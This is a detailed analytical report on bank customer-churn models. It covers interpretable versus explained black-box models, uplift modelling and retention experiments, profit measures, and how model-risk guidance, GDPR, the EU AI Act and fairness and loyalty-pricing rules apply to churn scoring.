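Cynthia Rudin, whose definition of a black box appeared in the first section, has argued since 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Her argument has three main parts.

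She first argues that a post hoc explanation can't match the black box everywhere. If it did, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some customers, and the person reading it usually can't tell which ones.

Her second argument is that the accuracy gap is often small or absent for tables with meaningful columns. Rudin and colleagues write in their 2021 survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, that "simple-yet-accurate models exist for so many real-world datasets". She adds that a readable model helps analysts notice errors in the data, and that fixing those errors can improve accuracy more than using a complicated model would.

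The third part explains why we can expect accurate simple models to exist. Many different models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. The 100 XGBoost models in the Taiwanese credit-card study support the first claim, since they predicted almost equally well but ranked many of their features differently. They don't show that any equally accurate model was simple.

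The evidence from churn data mostly supports the second argument, as long as the interpretable model can fit curves. The first argument applies well to LIME, which builds a simpler model that imitates the black box, but less well to SHAP. SHAP divides each score exactly, so its numbers aren't wrong in the same sense, but they leave out information that a reader is likely to need. For example, the two invented models in the previous section gave a customer with one product the same SHAP value, although a second product would lower her score in one model and raise it in the other. A GAM's product curve would show the effect of a second product, because it has separate values for one, two and three products.

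*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a long survey of the field, agrees with Rudin that complex models are not inherently more accurate, but maintains that complexity improves performance in some situations. The Amazon table and the fourth and fifth telecom datasets are examples. An analyst can't know in advance whether a bank's data will resemble these or ChurnModelling.csv.

*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) notes that interpretability is hard to define and even harder to measure. An EBM with ten curves and a few grids is readable by most standards, but one trained on the Royal Bank of Canada's 346 features would have 346 curves, and few people would study them all. The bank could cut the number of features first and lose some accuracy, or accept that staff will look only at the largest terms for each customer. In the second case, the relationship manager would see a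 short bar chart much like a SHAP chart, but it would show exact terms of the model, and an auditor could still inspect any curve in full.

The survey of explainable AI adds that an explanation must be approximate enough for its audience to understand without hiding essential features of the model. This applies to interpretable models too, since a manager who sees only three of an EBM's ten terms has an incomplete account of the model.

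Overlapping features cause problems for both approaches. If a bank gives an EBM both balance and balance per product, the training cycle will divide their shared effect between two curves, and neither curve will show the effect of a customer's balance. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes independent features. As with SHAP, the remedy is to drop redundant columns or explain them together.

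Another objection is that Rudin was mainly concerned with uses such as criminal justice and medicine, where a wrong explanation can hide a serious injustice. A misleading explanation of one churn score usually just leads to a badly aimed phone call. That weakens the case for banning black boxes in retention work, but it isn't a reason to prefer one. If an EBM finds only four fewer leavers per 1,000 calls, the bank gets exact explanations while giving up very little accuracy.

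A bank that builds its own models faces only small practical obstacles to using an EBM. In *TabArena*, an EBM took about three times as long to tune as LightGBM, but it scored 1,000 customers in 0.02 seconds, against 0.33 for LightGBM, because it only looks up values and adds them. The bank can train both models on the same customers and compare how many leavers each puts at the top of its list. A bank that buys its scores may not be able to make this comparison, because the supplier chooses the model and may keep it secret.

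## From an explained score to a retention offer

Once a bank has an explained score, it has to decide whether to contact the customer and what to offer. The usual approach is to try to reverse the main reasons for the score. If inactivity raised the score, the bank sends a reactivation offer, and if holding only one product raised it, the bank tries to sell a second. But an attribution only describes how the model used a feature to estimate the chance of leaving, so it doesn't show what would make the customer stay.

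### Why reversing a reason may not help

The invented model scores the example customer 0.60, mainly because she is over 50 and inactive. Her manager can't change her age, so inactivity looks like the factor to work on.

At least two histories fit her record. She may have lost the habit of using the account, in which case a reminder might help. Or she may have already decided to leave and moved her salary and bills to a competitor. Both histories would produce the same record, so no model or explanation that uses only that record can tell them apart.

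Suppose the bank emails 1,000 customers like her and offers a prize for logging in, and 400 of them do. Their records now show them as active, so the model scores them 0.30 instead of 0.60, and the expected number of leavers falls from 600 to 480. If the prize changed nothing except the logins, 600 will still leave. The bank's reports would show 120 customers saved, and the model would be less accurate because "active" now includes people who only wanted the prize.

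Cross-selling has the same problem. In ChurnModelling.csv, customers with two products left much less often than those with one. But they chose to have two, and people who already plan to stay are probably more likely to take a second product.

The strongest predictor in the Royal Bank of Canada study was the number of outside institutions a client had sent money to. Chopra and colleagues point out that intervening only to reduce that number would be "nonsensical". They suggest that managers use it as a prompt to find out whether the client is unhappy with prices, wants advice, or prefers to have several banks.

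Li and Yan tried to move from association to cause in the credit-card file with the R-learner, which estimates how churn changes with one feature after adjusting for the others. The method works only if the data include everything that affects both the feature and churn, and the file has no column for better offers from competitors or disputes over fees. Even a correct estimate would give the effect of making more transactions, which is different from the effect of an email asking for them.

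### Uplift and the four kinds of customer

What the bank needs to know is how much contact would change the customer's chance of leaving. This is the uplift:

uplift = chance of leaving without contact − chance of leaving with contact

In Verhelst, Petit and colleagues (2023), *Uplift vs. predictive modeling*, the four possible kinds of customer have these names:

| Type | Without contact | With contact |
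|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | Leaves | Stays |
| Sure thing | Stays | Stays |
| Lost cause | Leaves | Leaves |
| Do-not-disturb | Stays | Leaves |

Only persuadable customers are worth contacting. Do-not-disturb customers leave because of the contact, perhaps because it reminds them to compare prices or cancel. The bank can never be sure of a customer's type because it can't observe both what she does if contacted and what she does if not.

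Choosing customers by churn score can lead a bank to call the wrong people. In a made-up example, a bank has time to call 1,000 customers and can choose from three groups of that size, whose churn scores are perfectly calibrated.

| Group | Score | Persuadable | Lost cause | Do-not-disturb | Sure thing | Departures prevented by calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50, inactive, one product | 0.60 | 30 | 570 | 20 | 380 | 10 |
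| Over 50, active, one product | 0.30 | 100 | 200 | 10 | 690 | 90 |
| Younger, active, several products | 0.10 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 860 | −20 |

In the first group, 600 customers leave if the bank calls nobody and 590 leave if it calls everyone. Most of them have already moved their business elsewhere. Calling the second group prevents nine times as many departures, although its members are half as likely to leave. Calling the third group causes more customers to leave. Choosing a group by precision would favour the first, because 60% of its customers leave.

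To estimate uplift, a bank contacts a random sample of customers and leaves a comparable sample alone. The simplest method, the T-learner, trains one churn model on the contacted customers and another on the rest, then subtracts one score from the other. The difference is the estimated uplift, which SHAP can also explain. In the example, inactivity raises the churn score but lowers the uplift, from 0.09 to 0.01 among customers over 50 with one product. Inactivity would therefore appear as a reason to call in an explanation of the churn score, but as a reason not to call in an explanation of the uplift.

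### What happened when companies contacted customers

Randomised experiments show that contacting customers can help, do nothing or cause harm. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) describes a test of offering customers a cheaper, better-fitting phone plan. The test covered 65,000 mobile customers in South America, according to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* describes an experiment in which a large telecom company randomly chose which likely leavers to put on its call list. *A churn prediction dataset from the telecom sector* (Verhelst, Mercier and colleagues, 2023) reports on three campaigns in which Orange Belgium called customers whom its churn model rated as high-risk.

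| Experiment | Left without contact | Left with contact |
|---|---|---|
| Plan recommendations, South America | 6% | 10% |
| Likely leavers listed for a call | 17.2% | 15.3% |
| High-risk customers, Orange Belgium | 3.6% | 3.4% |

The plan offers were meant to save customers money, but the share who left within three months rose by two-thirds. The second experiment is the best evidence here for calling people because they look likely to leave, although the calls prevented only about two departures per 100 customers listed.

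The Orange Belgium result is too uncertain to show whether the calls reduced departures. The dataset has 11,896 customers, about a quarter of whom the company did not call, as a control group. The 0.2-point difference has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.8 points, so the calls could have had any effect from preventing a quarter of departures to increasing them by a sixth. Detecting a true effect of 0.2 points would take roughly 130,000 customers in each group.

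Verhelst, Mercier and colleagues also estimate the share of each customer type at Orange Belgium: 93.1% sure things, 3.5% persuadable, 3.2% do-not-disturb and 0.1% lost causes. They conclude that hardly any customers would leave whether or not they were called. That conclusion comes mostly from their method, which treats a customer's outcomes with and without the call as unrelated once her features are known. The features explain very little here, so simply multiplying the overall churn rates with and without the call gives nearly the same four shares. The data fit equally well with 3.4% lost causes, 0.2% persuadable customers and nobody put off by the call.

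### Uplift models against churn models

Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, used two field experiments to test whether companies should contact the customers most likely to leave. A North American membership organisation added a gift to the renewal letters of randomly chosen customers, and a Middle Eastern mobile company texted randomly chosen customers an offer of extra credit for topping up (American Marketing Association, *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award*, 2023).

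Ascarza then used random forests to estimate each customer's sensitivity to the offer from past behaviour and demographics. Because the offer was assigned at random, she could compare targeting rules without running a new campaign. For each rule, she could take the customers it would have chosen and compare the churn rates of those who did and didn't receive the offer.

Choosing customers by their sensitivity to the offer instead of their risk of leaving lowered churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, making the offer to the riskiest customers raised churn. *Why you should stop predicting customer churn and start using uplift models* (Devriendt, Berrevoets and Verbeke, 2021) also found that uplift models did better than churn prediction models in a real retention case.

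At Orange Belgium, uplift models did not clearly outperform an ordinary churn model. Verhelst, Mercier and colleagues ranked the company's customers with one churn model and two uplift models, and measured how many departures the calls prevented among the customers ranked highest. The churn model scored 0.26 and the uplift models 0.25 and 0.19, but the scores varied by about 0.4 between runs, so the results don't show which model is better. The researchers add that the company has also found churn models more effective in practice.

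Both results are plausible because uplift is harder to estimate than churn. An uplift model estimates the difference between two probabilities, so its result contains the random errors in both. Verhelst, Petit and colleagues show that in most cases the churn model does better once the uplift model's random error passes a certain size. The comparison also depends on how much the features reveal about who leaves. A churn model can therefore be the better choice for a small bank with little experimental data, if riskier customers are also easier to persuade. In the made-up example above they are not, and a bank can only find out by experiment whether this holds for its own customers.

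A subscription service found a similar pattern. It had been sending retention messages to customers whose predicted chance of staying was below 0.391. *Segment Discovery* (2024) reports a randomised test of a message encouraging customers to learn more about the service. Customers who scored above 0.6 hardly responded, as one would expect of sure things. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (Sapru, 2025) probably describes the same experiment, since the cut-off is identical, and reports that customers with very low scores reacted badly to the message.

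Sapru's headline result is less convincing. An uplift model that contacted only 6.47% of customers supposedly raised retention by 3.9% compared with contacting nobody. To do that, the message must have stopped more than half of its recipients from leaving. The figure comes from reweighting the experiment's data, a method that can be very noisy when a rule selects few customers. A more stable version of the calculation gives retention of 93.4% for the uplift model and 93.0% for the old rule, which contacted 34.69% of customers. The uplift model would still have achieved about the same retention with a fifth of the messages.

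Most of this evidence comes from phone companies, though the idea has a history in finance. The consultancy paper *Identifying who can be saved and who will be driven away* (Stochastic Solutions, 2007) urged financial firms to target customers who could be saved. More recently, *Optimizing Preferential Rate in Retail Lending with Causal Inference and Domain Adaptation*, by Kim, Kim and Kim, set out to estimate how each customer of the Korean lender Hyundai Capital responds to an interest rate discount. This study concerns loan pricing and doesn't show whether a call would keep someone's current account.

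### A table that turns reasons into offers

Gaddamwar's telecom framework covers every step from score to offer. The model scores every subscriber and sorts them into three risk tiers, with cut-offs at 0.40 and 0.70. SHAP and LIME then identify each subscriber's top three features, and a lookup table matches these to an action. The retention specialist sees the tier, three reasons in plain language and the recommended action.

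| Leading features | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| New customer on a month-to-month contract | Discounted annual contract |
| Fibre-optic service with high monthly charges | Service review and a bill credit |
| Pays by electronic check | Incentive to switch to automatic payment |
| No technical support | Free 60-day trial of technical support |

The table means that specialists no longer have to interpret plots, but it reverses reasons in the way described above. Among the fictional company's customers, 45.3% of those paying by electronic check left, compared with 15.2% of those paying automatically by credit card. Gaddamwar interprets electronic checks as a sign of low engagement, yet the framework is based on the assumption that switching to automatic payment would itself reduce churn. If low engagement is the real cause, a customer who switches for the incentive will be just as disengaged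 afterwards. The annual contract is better justified, because it makes leaving expensive whatever the customer's motives.

The offer also depends on which three features rank highest. If the ranking changes when the company retrains its model, the same customer gets a different offer.

Gaddamwar projects savings of $199,000 to $319,000 per campaign without having tested the estimate in a real one. The calculation starts with the 1,408 subscribers who have the highest scores, of whom about 937 would leave. It assumes that 25% to 40% of those 937 accept an offer and stay, and that each customer kept is worth $850. It deducts nothing for calls, discounts or offers to the 471 who would have stayed.

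The assumed response is also high. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* reports that putting likely leavers on a call list prevented about 11% of their departures. The same rate here would save about 103 customers, worth $88,000 before costs.

The framework can replace these assumptions with measurements. It holds back a control group, compares each action's retention rate with the control group's, and updates the table. With enough customers, this would show which offers work, and the company could train an uplift model on the results.

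### Counting the profit

A retention campaign can prevent departures and still lose money. A blog post by Johannes Haupt gives the standard formula for the expected profit from contacting one customer:

$$\Pi = \beta\gamma(V-\delta-c) + \beta(1-\gamma)(-c) + (1-\beta)(-\delta-c)$$

Here β is the chance that the customer would leave, γ is the chance that an offer would persuade a leaver to stay, V is the customer's future value, δ is the cost of the offer and c is the cost of making contact. The three terms cover a leaver who accepts the offer, a leaver who refuses it, and a customer who would have stayed anyway and takes it.

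Haupt reports trouble reconciling this formula with the uplift view, probably partly because the formula has no term for do-not-disturb customers. It assumes that everyone who would have stayed without a call still stays after one.

*e-Profits* (Manzoor, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) reviews two measures that evaluate churn models by profit instead of ROC-AUC. The maximum profit criterion estimates a campaign's profit from the model's right and wrong classifications. Expected maximum profit also accounts for uncertainty about how many leavers will accept a retention offer, and identifies what share of customers to contact for the highest profit. Both usually give every customer the same value, whereas the e-Profits measure calculates each customer's value from monthly revenue and an estimated retention rate.

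e-Profits also counts the customer's full value for every leaver the model flags, as if every offer worked. In the paper's example, a model flags two leavers worth 150 each and one stayer, and e-Profits comes to 228.8. If only 25% of leavers accepted the offer and the costs stayed the same, the expected profit would be 3.8.

The omission can reverse a ranking. For the three made-up groups above, suppose that a customer is worth 500, a call costs 10 and an offer costs 20 if the customer stays and takes it:

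| Score | Full credit for every leaver | Standard formula | Also counting customers put off by the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 270,000 | −3,600 | −13,200 |
| 0.30 | 120,000 | 24,000 | 19,200 |
| 0.10 | 20,000 | −18,400 | −37,600 |

Only the second group is worth calling, but the full-credit calculation ranks the first group far higher. A profit measure that leaves out how customers respond to the offer is therefore no better than a churn score.

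The 0.09 threshold in the first section has the same weakness, because it is right only if contact always works. With the same costs, the threshold rises to 0.29 if contact works for one leaver in four, and to 0.50 if it works for one in ten.

Companies can also train a model directly on profit, as Lemmens and Gupta did in *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*. Their model ranks customers by how much contacting them would change future income, after costs, and its training penalises errors more heavily where more money is at stake. In two field experiments, its campaigns were significantly more profitable than those of competing models, which is much stronger evidence than a projection. *Profit-driven churn prediction for the mutual fund industry* covers a narrower case, a Chilean fund company whose customer segments differed greatly in value. It sets a separate threshold for each segment,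 so the company contacts valuable customers at a different level of risk from the others.

### Whether explanations help staff choose

Explanations could still be useful if they helped staff pick better offers. Gaddamwar claims that the SHAP plot for one high-risk subscriber would make the case for a contract upgrade obvious to a specialist with no knowledge of machine learning, but the paper doesn't test this. The students' success in noticing that the wolf and husky classifier relied on snow is only indirect evidence, because they were looking for a fault in a model, while a retention manager has to guess what would change a customer's mind.

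A bank could measure the benefit by assigning customers at random to four groups:

1. Nobody contacts the customer.
2. A manager makes contact after seeing only the customer's record.
3. The manager also sees the churn score.
4. The manager also sees the score and its SHAP or LIME explanation.

The difference in churn between the third and fourth groups measures the value of the explanation. The bank needs the first group to tell whether any of the calls helped, and the third to avoid crediting the explanation with a benefit that came from the score.

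The difference is likely to be small, so the experiment would have to be large. If about 20% of customers leave, detecting a one-point difference takes about 25,000 customers in each group. A smaller bank could instead check whether managers choose different offers when they see explanations. If the offers stay the same, the explanations can't be improving them. Different offers could still be worse, since a stated reason may make a manager more confident in an offer that doesn't work.

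### Putting attributions into words

Few managers want to read a SHAP plot, so some developers use language models to turn attributions into sentences. The energy-systems study that averaged LIME's local R² used a language model to write its explanations. Royal Bank of Canada staff can ask a conversational agent about predictions and trends, and the agent retrieves the scores from an internal service. Retrieving the scores should make invented numbers less likely, but Chopra and colleagues report no tests of the agent's answers or of how staff use them.

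For the example customer, an accurate sentence would be: "The model scores this customer 0.60, against an average of 0.25, mainly because she is over 50 and her account is inactive." A more fluent version might be: "She is likely to leave because she has stopped using her account, so encouraging her to log in should reduce the risk." The second sentence turns an association into a cause and adds a recommendation that the model does not support, even though it contains no wrong numbers.

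Software can check the numbers, signs and feature names in such a text against the SHAP output. Causal wording is harder to check automatically, since "because" can refer to either the model's calculation or the customer's motives. A fixed template avoids the problem if someone checks its wording once, and it is enough for a list of three reasons. A language model is more useful for follow-up questions, which are often about what would make the customer stay. To answer that, it would need the results of past offers as well as the attributions.

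## Accountability for churn decisions

A manager who acts on an explained score may later have to justify the call, or the missing offer, to someone else. Inside the bank, the model's owner answers to a validator who did not build the model. The bank answers to its supervisor for how it controls its models, and to customers for how it uses their data. An attribution helps with only some of the questions they ask:

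| Who asks | Question | What an attribution answers | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | What does the model rely on? | Which features move the scores most | The date of each feature, and tests on later customers |
| Validator | Does the score suit this use? | Nothing | Results of past offers, with a control group |
| Supervisor | Who checked the model, and what did they change? | Nothing | Named owners, validation reports, monitoring records |
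| Customer | Why did I get this score? | Which of her details raised or lowered it, compared with a chosen group | Plain wording, and the source of each detail |
| Customer | What would have changed the result? | Nothing reliable | Her record, altered and scored again |
| Customer | Will you stop profiling me? | Nothing | A list of people whom the bank must not score |
| Any of them | Do older and younger customers get the same offers? | Whether age moves the score | Offer rates for each age group |

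### Owner and validator

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued with the other two main US bank regulators in April 2026, calls the validator's work "effective challenge". Validators need expertise, independence from the developers and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

SHAP and LIME help a validator find things to challenge in a churn model. If transaction count ranks highest in a card model, for example, the validator can ask whether the bank stopped counting transactions before departing customers closed their cards. The validator couldn't settle this from the ranking, or even from an interpretable model whose scores can be recomputed, so the model's owner has to produce dated records.

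The guidance also warns that a sound model can carry high risk if people misuse it. In retention work, the most likely misuse is to rely on an accurate churn score to predict which customers an offer will persuade.

Gaddamwar's lookup table, which matches leading features to offers, may escape review even though it determines what the customer receives. The guidance excludes rule-based processes from its definition of a model if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them, and the table could fall under that exclusion. A validator should review the score, the explanation and the table together.

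Models bought from suppliers are harder to check than models a bank builds itself. In the Bank of England's survey, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they use, and they attributed this to outside suppliers. A bank can run LIME and KernelSHAP on a supplier's model, but it can't use them to find out what data the supplier trained on or whether there was data leakage.

### Bank and supervisor

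US supervisors ask for less than many churn papers imply. The April guidance creates no enforceable standards, and regulators have committed not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI but covers ordinary machine learning, including churn models.

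The guidance mentions explanation once, where it lists "interpretability measures" and benchmarking against other models as practical ways to assess a model's design if its theory is hard to evaluate. LIME and SHAP would count as interpretability measures, and comparing a LightGBM model with an EBM would count as benchmarking.

Earlier US material was more explicit. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, cite a 2021 handbook in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) called for banks to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The OCC withdrew both that handbook and the 2011 guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, so papers that cite either as current US expectations are out of date.

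In the same bulletin, the OCC said it would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. The Financial Express reported in June 2026 that US regulators were questioning banks about their AI but had not yet prescribed rules.

How much checking a churn model gets depends on its materiality, which combines its purpose with how much the business relies on it. Regulators consider models that measure financial risk or meet regulatory requirements riskier than others, so a churn model would usually rank low. The guidance allows a bank to only list and monitor an immaterial model. If the bank starts using the same score to set prices, however, sound practice calls for fresh analysis of the new use.

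The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, published its model risk principles in May 2023. They took effect a year later for banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report, the PRA describes explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. It treats a lack of explainability as one source of a model's complexity, and complexity raises the risk rating that determines how closely a bank must check the model. The PRA doesn't require SHAP or any other method. A curve showing how churn risk changes with age would fit its description much better than a waterfall plot in log-odds.

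Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that only a few national authorities have model risk guidelines, and that these concentrate on capital models. Most never mention explainability, though it is implicit in requirements that directors understand the models, that documents set out assumptions and limits, and that independent staff validate the design. The guidelines also don't explicitly cover what a bank owes customers affected by a model.

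Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose tying the required explanation to the risk of the use. A developer who wants a complex model would have to show how much better it performs than simpler challenger models. Supervisors could tolerate a modest shortfall in explainability if the performance gain were clear and significant and there were safeguards such as repeatability tests, human oversight and a quick way to switch the model off. They also doubt that any single explanation method is informative enough for a complex model.

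That exemption would be hard to justify for boosted trees on the public bank dataset, because XGBoost would identify only about four more leavers per 1,000 calls than an EBM. A supervisor might well allow boosted trees anyway, because a wasted phone call does little harm.

### What bank executives would accept

Many bankers would consider a similar trade for decisions with much higher stakes. FT Longitude, a research company owned by the Financial Times, surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports that 63% would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance. Gibson's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes the question more fully, reporting that these executives were willing to use a model with little or no transparency if it offered better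 performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one.

The question was premised on a performance gain, which is often tiny on churn data. The survey also covered credit and risk decisions, so it is not direct evidence about retention teams. Willingness to use AI is also different from actual use, and only 10% of respondents reported that AI already makes autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in their banks.

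SAS and Microsoft sponsored the research. Both sell AI software to banks, and SAS sells tools for governing models, so findings of weak governance suit their business. Only 18% of the executives reported fully working governance processes for AI models, and 26% had no dedicated policy on AI model risk. EconoTimes reports that 92% had at least one AI model running outside formal governance, but Gibson gives the same figure for large language models only. Gibson's version would not cover churn models, which are not language models.

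### The customer's rights over her data

In the EU, customers' strongest right over churn scoring is the right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing, rather than any right to an explanation. Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them object at any time without giving a reason, and the bank must then stop. The right also covers profiling for direct marketing, which almost certainly includes scoring customers to decide who gets a retention offer. The bank must tell customers about this right no later than when it first contacts them.

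Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed only with her explicit consent, under a specific law, or when they are necessary for a contract. Under Article 15, she can then ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified these articles. In Case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a bank can't avoid Article 22 by having a manager approve whatever the churn model recommends.

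The second condition still exempts most churn scoring, because a phone call or a fee waiver rarely affects anyone as much as a refused loan. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities took the view that targeted advertising typically has no similarly significant effect, though it can if it is intrusive or exploits a person's weaknesses. A customer could still ask to see her churn score, since it is personal data.

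In Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court settled what a company must explain when Article 22 applies. A mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. It suggested that a company might meet the standard by telling a person to what extent different data would have changed the result. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

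That suggestion describes a counterfactual, and SHAP values are a poor way to produce one. Suppose the invented bank sends offers to everyone who scores 0.40 or more, and the example customer, who scores 0.60, asks whether she would still have received one if she had been using her account. The model would have scored her 0.30, so she would not have received an offer. Subtracting her SHAP value for inactivity, 0.115, from 0.60 gives 0.485, which wrongly implies that she would have.

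Neither ruling binds UK courts. The UK has kept the right to object to marketing, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows solely automated decisions more widely than EU law does, with safeguards such as a right to human review. The European Commission proposed new wording for the EU's Article 22 in November 2025, so a bank should check the current text before relying on older advice.

### Churn scores and the AI Act

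The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on a closed list of "high-risk" uses. One entry covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, but no entry names churn scoring. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude systems that classify customers for personalised marketing from the credit entry, provided the classification plays no part in assessing creditworthiness. The law firm ADVANT Nctm reads the draft the same way.

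A bank could accidentally lose that exclusion if it tries to keep customers by raising their credit-card limits and uses one system to combine the churn score with an estimate of whether each customer can repay. The Commission counts an extension of a card limit among essential services, and it treats linked components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor tasks, but never those that profile people, as churn scoring does.

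The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. National authorities are likely to use the guidelines as a starting point, although the guidelines are not law.

The rules for listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation has been in force since 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027. A bank whose churn system does feed into credit decisions therefore has about a year to prepare.

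The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only those that rely on a listed high-risk system. The right doesn't cover decisions based on an ordinary churn score.

The GDPR and the AI Act don't normally require companies to explain automated decisions about retention offers, and neither law names SHAP or any other method. Karim and colleagues overstate the requirement when they write that both laws oblige companies to give meaningful explanations of automated decisions that affect their customers. They also suggest SHAP for "adverse-action review", a term from US credit law, which requires lenders to give reasons for decisions such as refusing a loan. Not receiving a retention offer isn't an adverse action.

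The paper's limitations section is more careful, warning that SHAP alone does not provide full regulatory explainability, which also requires governance, stable explanations, bias analysis across protected groups, documentation and monitoring. The law does not require SHAP for an ordinary churn score, and where it does require an explanation, a SHAP chart alone would probably not be enough.

### Offers that depend on age, gender or country

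Age leads the SHAP rankings for ChurnModelling.csv, and the inputs also include gender and country. Karim and colleagues see this as an opportunity, since the age signal "enables demographic tailoring of both message and channel". A compliance officer would first want to know which customers get an offer.

Suppose the invented bank, where 30% of customers are over 50, makes an offer to everyone who scores 0.30 or more. Out of 1,000 customers, it makes offers to 225 of the 300 who are over 50 and to none of the 700 who are younger, although a quarter of the younger, inactive customers with one product will leave.

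A SHAP explanation can reveal that a customer's churn score depends on age. In the example customer's chart, age is the largest contribution when the background is all the bank's customers. But a different background can hide this. If the analyst compares her only with other customers over 50, the starting score is 0.425, and SHAP assigns 0.15 to inactivity, 0.025 to holding one product and zero to age.

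That is a serious weakness when the bank is answering a complaint. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Bordt and colleagues, who argue that post hoc explanations fail in such adversarial settings because they are ambiguous and open to manipulation. A reviewer should therefore ask which background data the bank used, or run the explanation herself.

The influence of age can also be spread over several bars. Karim and colleagues' model uses age, a flag for customers over 60, and the ratios of years with the bank and credit score to age. Anyone who looks only at the bar labelled "Age" will underestimate age's influence. Adding up the four attributions gives a better idea, though the ratios also reflect tenure and credit score.

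Comparing offer rates across age groups is the more direct test. It needs no explainer and also picks up the effects of proxies for age. A bank that removes age from its model should expect lower precision. In the invented bank, 48% of the 225 customers flagged by the model that uses age would leave. Without age, the best list of similar length is the 250 inactive customers with one product, and 36% of them would leave.

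Whether unequal offers are unlawful depends on the trait and the country:

- EU law prohibits sex discrimination in the supply of services, but has no general equivalent for age outside employment, although some member states do.
- The UK's Equality Act 2010 covers sex, race and age, with a broad exception that lets financial firms use age.
- In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers sex, age and national origin, but only in credit. It could apply to a retention offer on a credit card but not to one on a savings account.

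Country is less clear-cut because the column in ChurnModelling.csv probably records where customers live or bank, which isn't the same as nationality but can be a proxy for it. Customers listed under Germany left more often, so a bank using a model that includes country would tend to make them more offers than it makes to customers listed under France with the same accounts.

Testing for bias by ethnicity or health means processing data that the GDPR specially protects. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendment widened the legal basis for some processing to detect bias. Age, gender and country of residence are not specially protected, so a bank can check its offers for bias by those three attributes without relying on the amendment.

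### Higher prices for customers who will stay

A bank can also use a churn score in reverse, by giving its worst terms to people who are unlikely to leave. The arithmetic is tempting. Suppose a firm earns £30 a year from each of two customers and is considering a price rise of £30:

| Customer | Chance of leaving now | Chance after the rise | Expected profit now | Expected profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
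| Rarely compares prices | 0.05 | 0.07 | £28.50 | £55.80 |
| Ready to switch | 0.30 | 0.70 | £21.00 | £18.00 |

The price rise is profitable only for the first customer. These numbers are made up, but UK insurers did something similar for years, raising home and motor premiums at renewal for customers they expected to stay. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that about six million policyholders were paying high prices in 2018. They would have saved £1.2 billion that year if they had paid the average price for their risk.

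Since January 2022, the FCA has banned insurers from quoting home and motor customers a higher renewal price than they would offer an equivalent new customer through the same sales channel. Ireland brought in its own ban later that year but still lets insurers give discounts to new customers.

The ban doesn't cover banks, but banks have the same incentive. In 2018 the charity Citizens Advice complained to the competition authority that loyal customers were paying more in five markets, including savings accounts and mortgages. In January 2020 the FCA proposed that each bank pay a single rate on its older easy-access savings accounts, but it did not bring in the rule. Since July 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms, including banks, to check that their prices give retail customers fair value.

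EU law offers less protection against personalised savings rates. The Commission's draft excludes systems that only set prices from the AI Act's credit entry, even if they use data from a credit assessment. Under the 2018 data protection guidelines, personalised pricing could count as a significant effect for Article 22, but the example given is a price so high that it shuts someone out of a service. Half a percentage point less interest on savings would be far less serious. Setting a savings rate probably isn't direct marketing, so a saver would have only the weaker general right to object, which a bank can override if it shows compelling grounds.

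Explanations do little to reveal this harm. A SHAP chart for a loyal saver would correctly show that regular activity and several products lower her churn score. It would not show that the bank uses the low score to pay her less interest, unless an analyst also explained the pricing model and found the churn score among its inputs. The FCA's rule avoids the problem by comparing two prices, so nobody has to understand the model that set them. A validator can do the same for savings by comparing the rates for existing and new customers and breaking down the difference by churn score and age.
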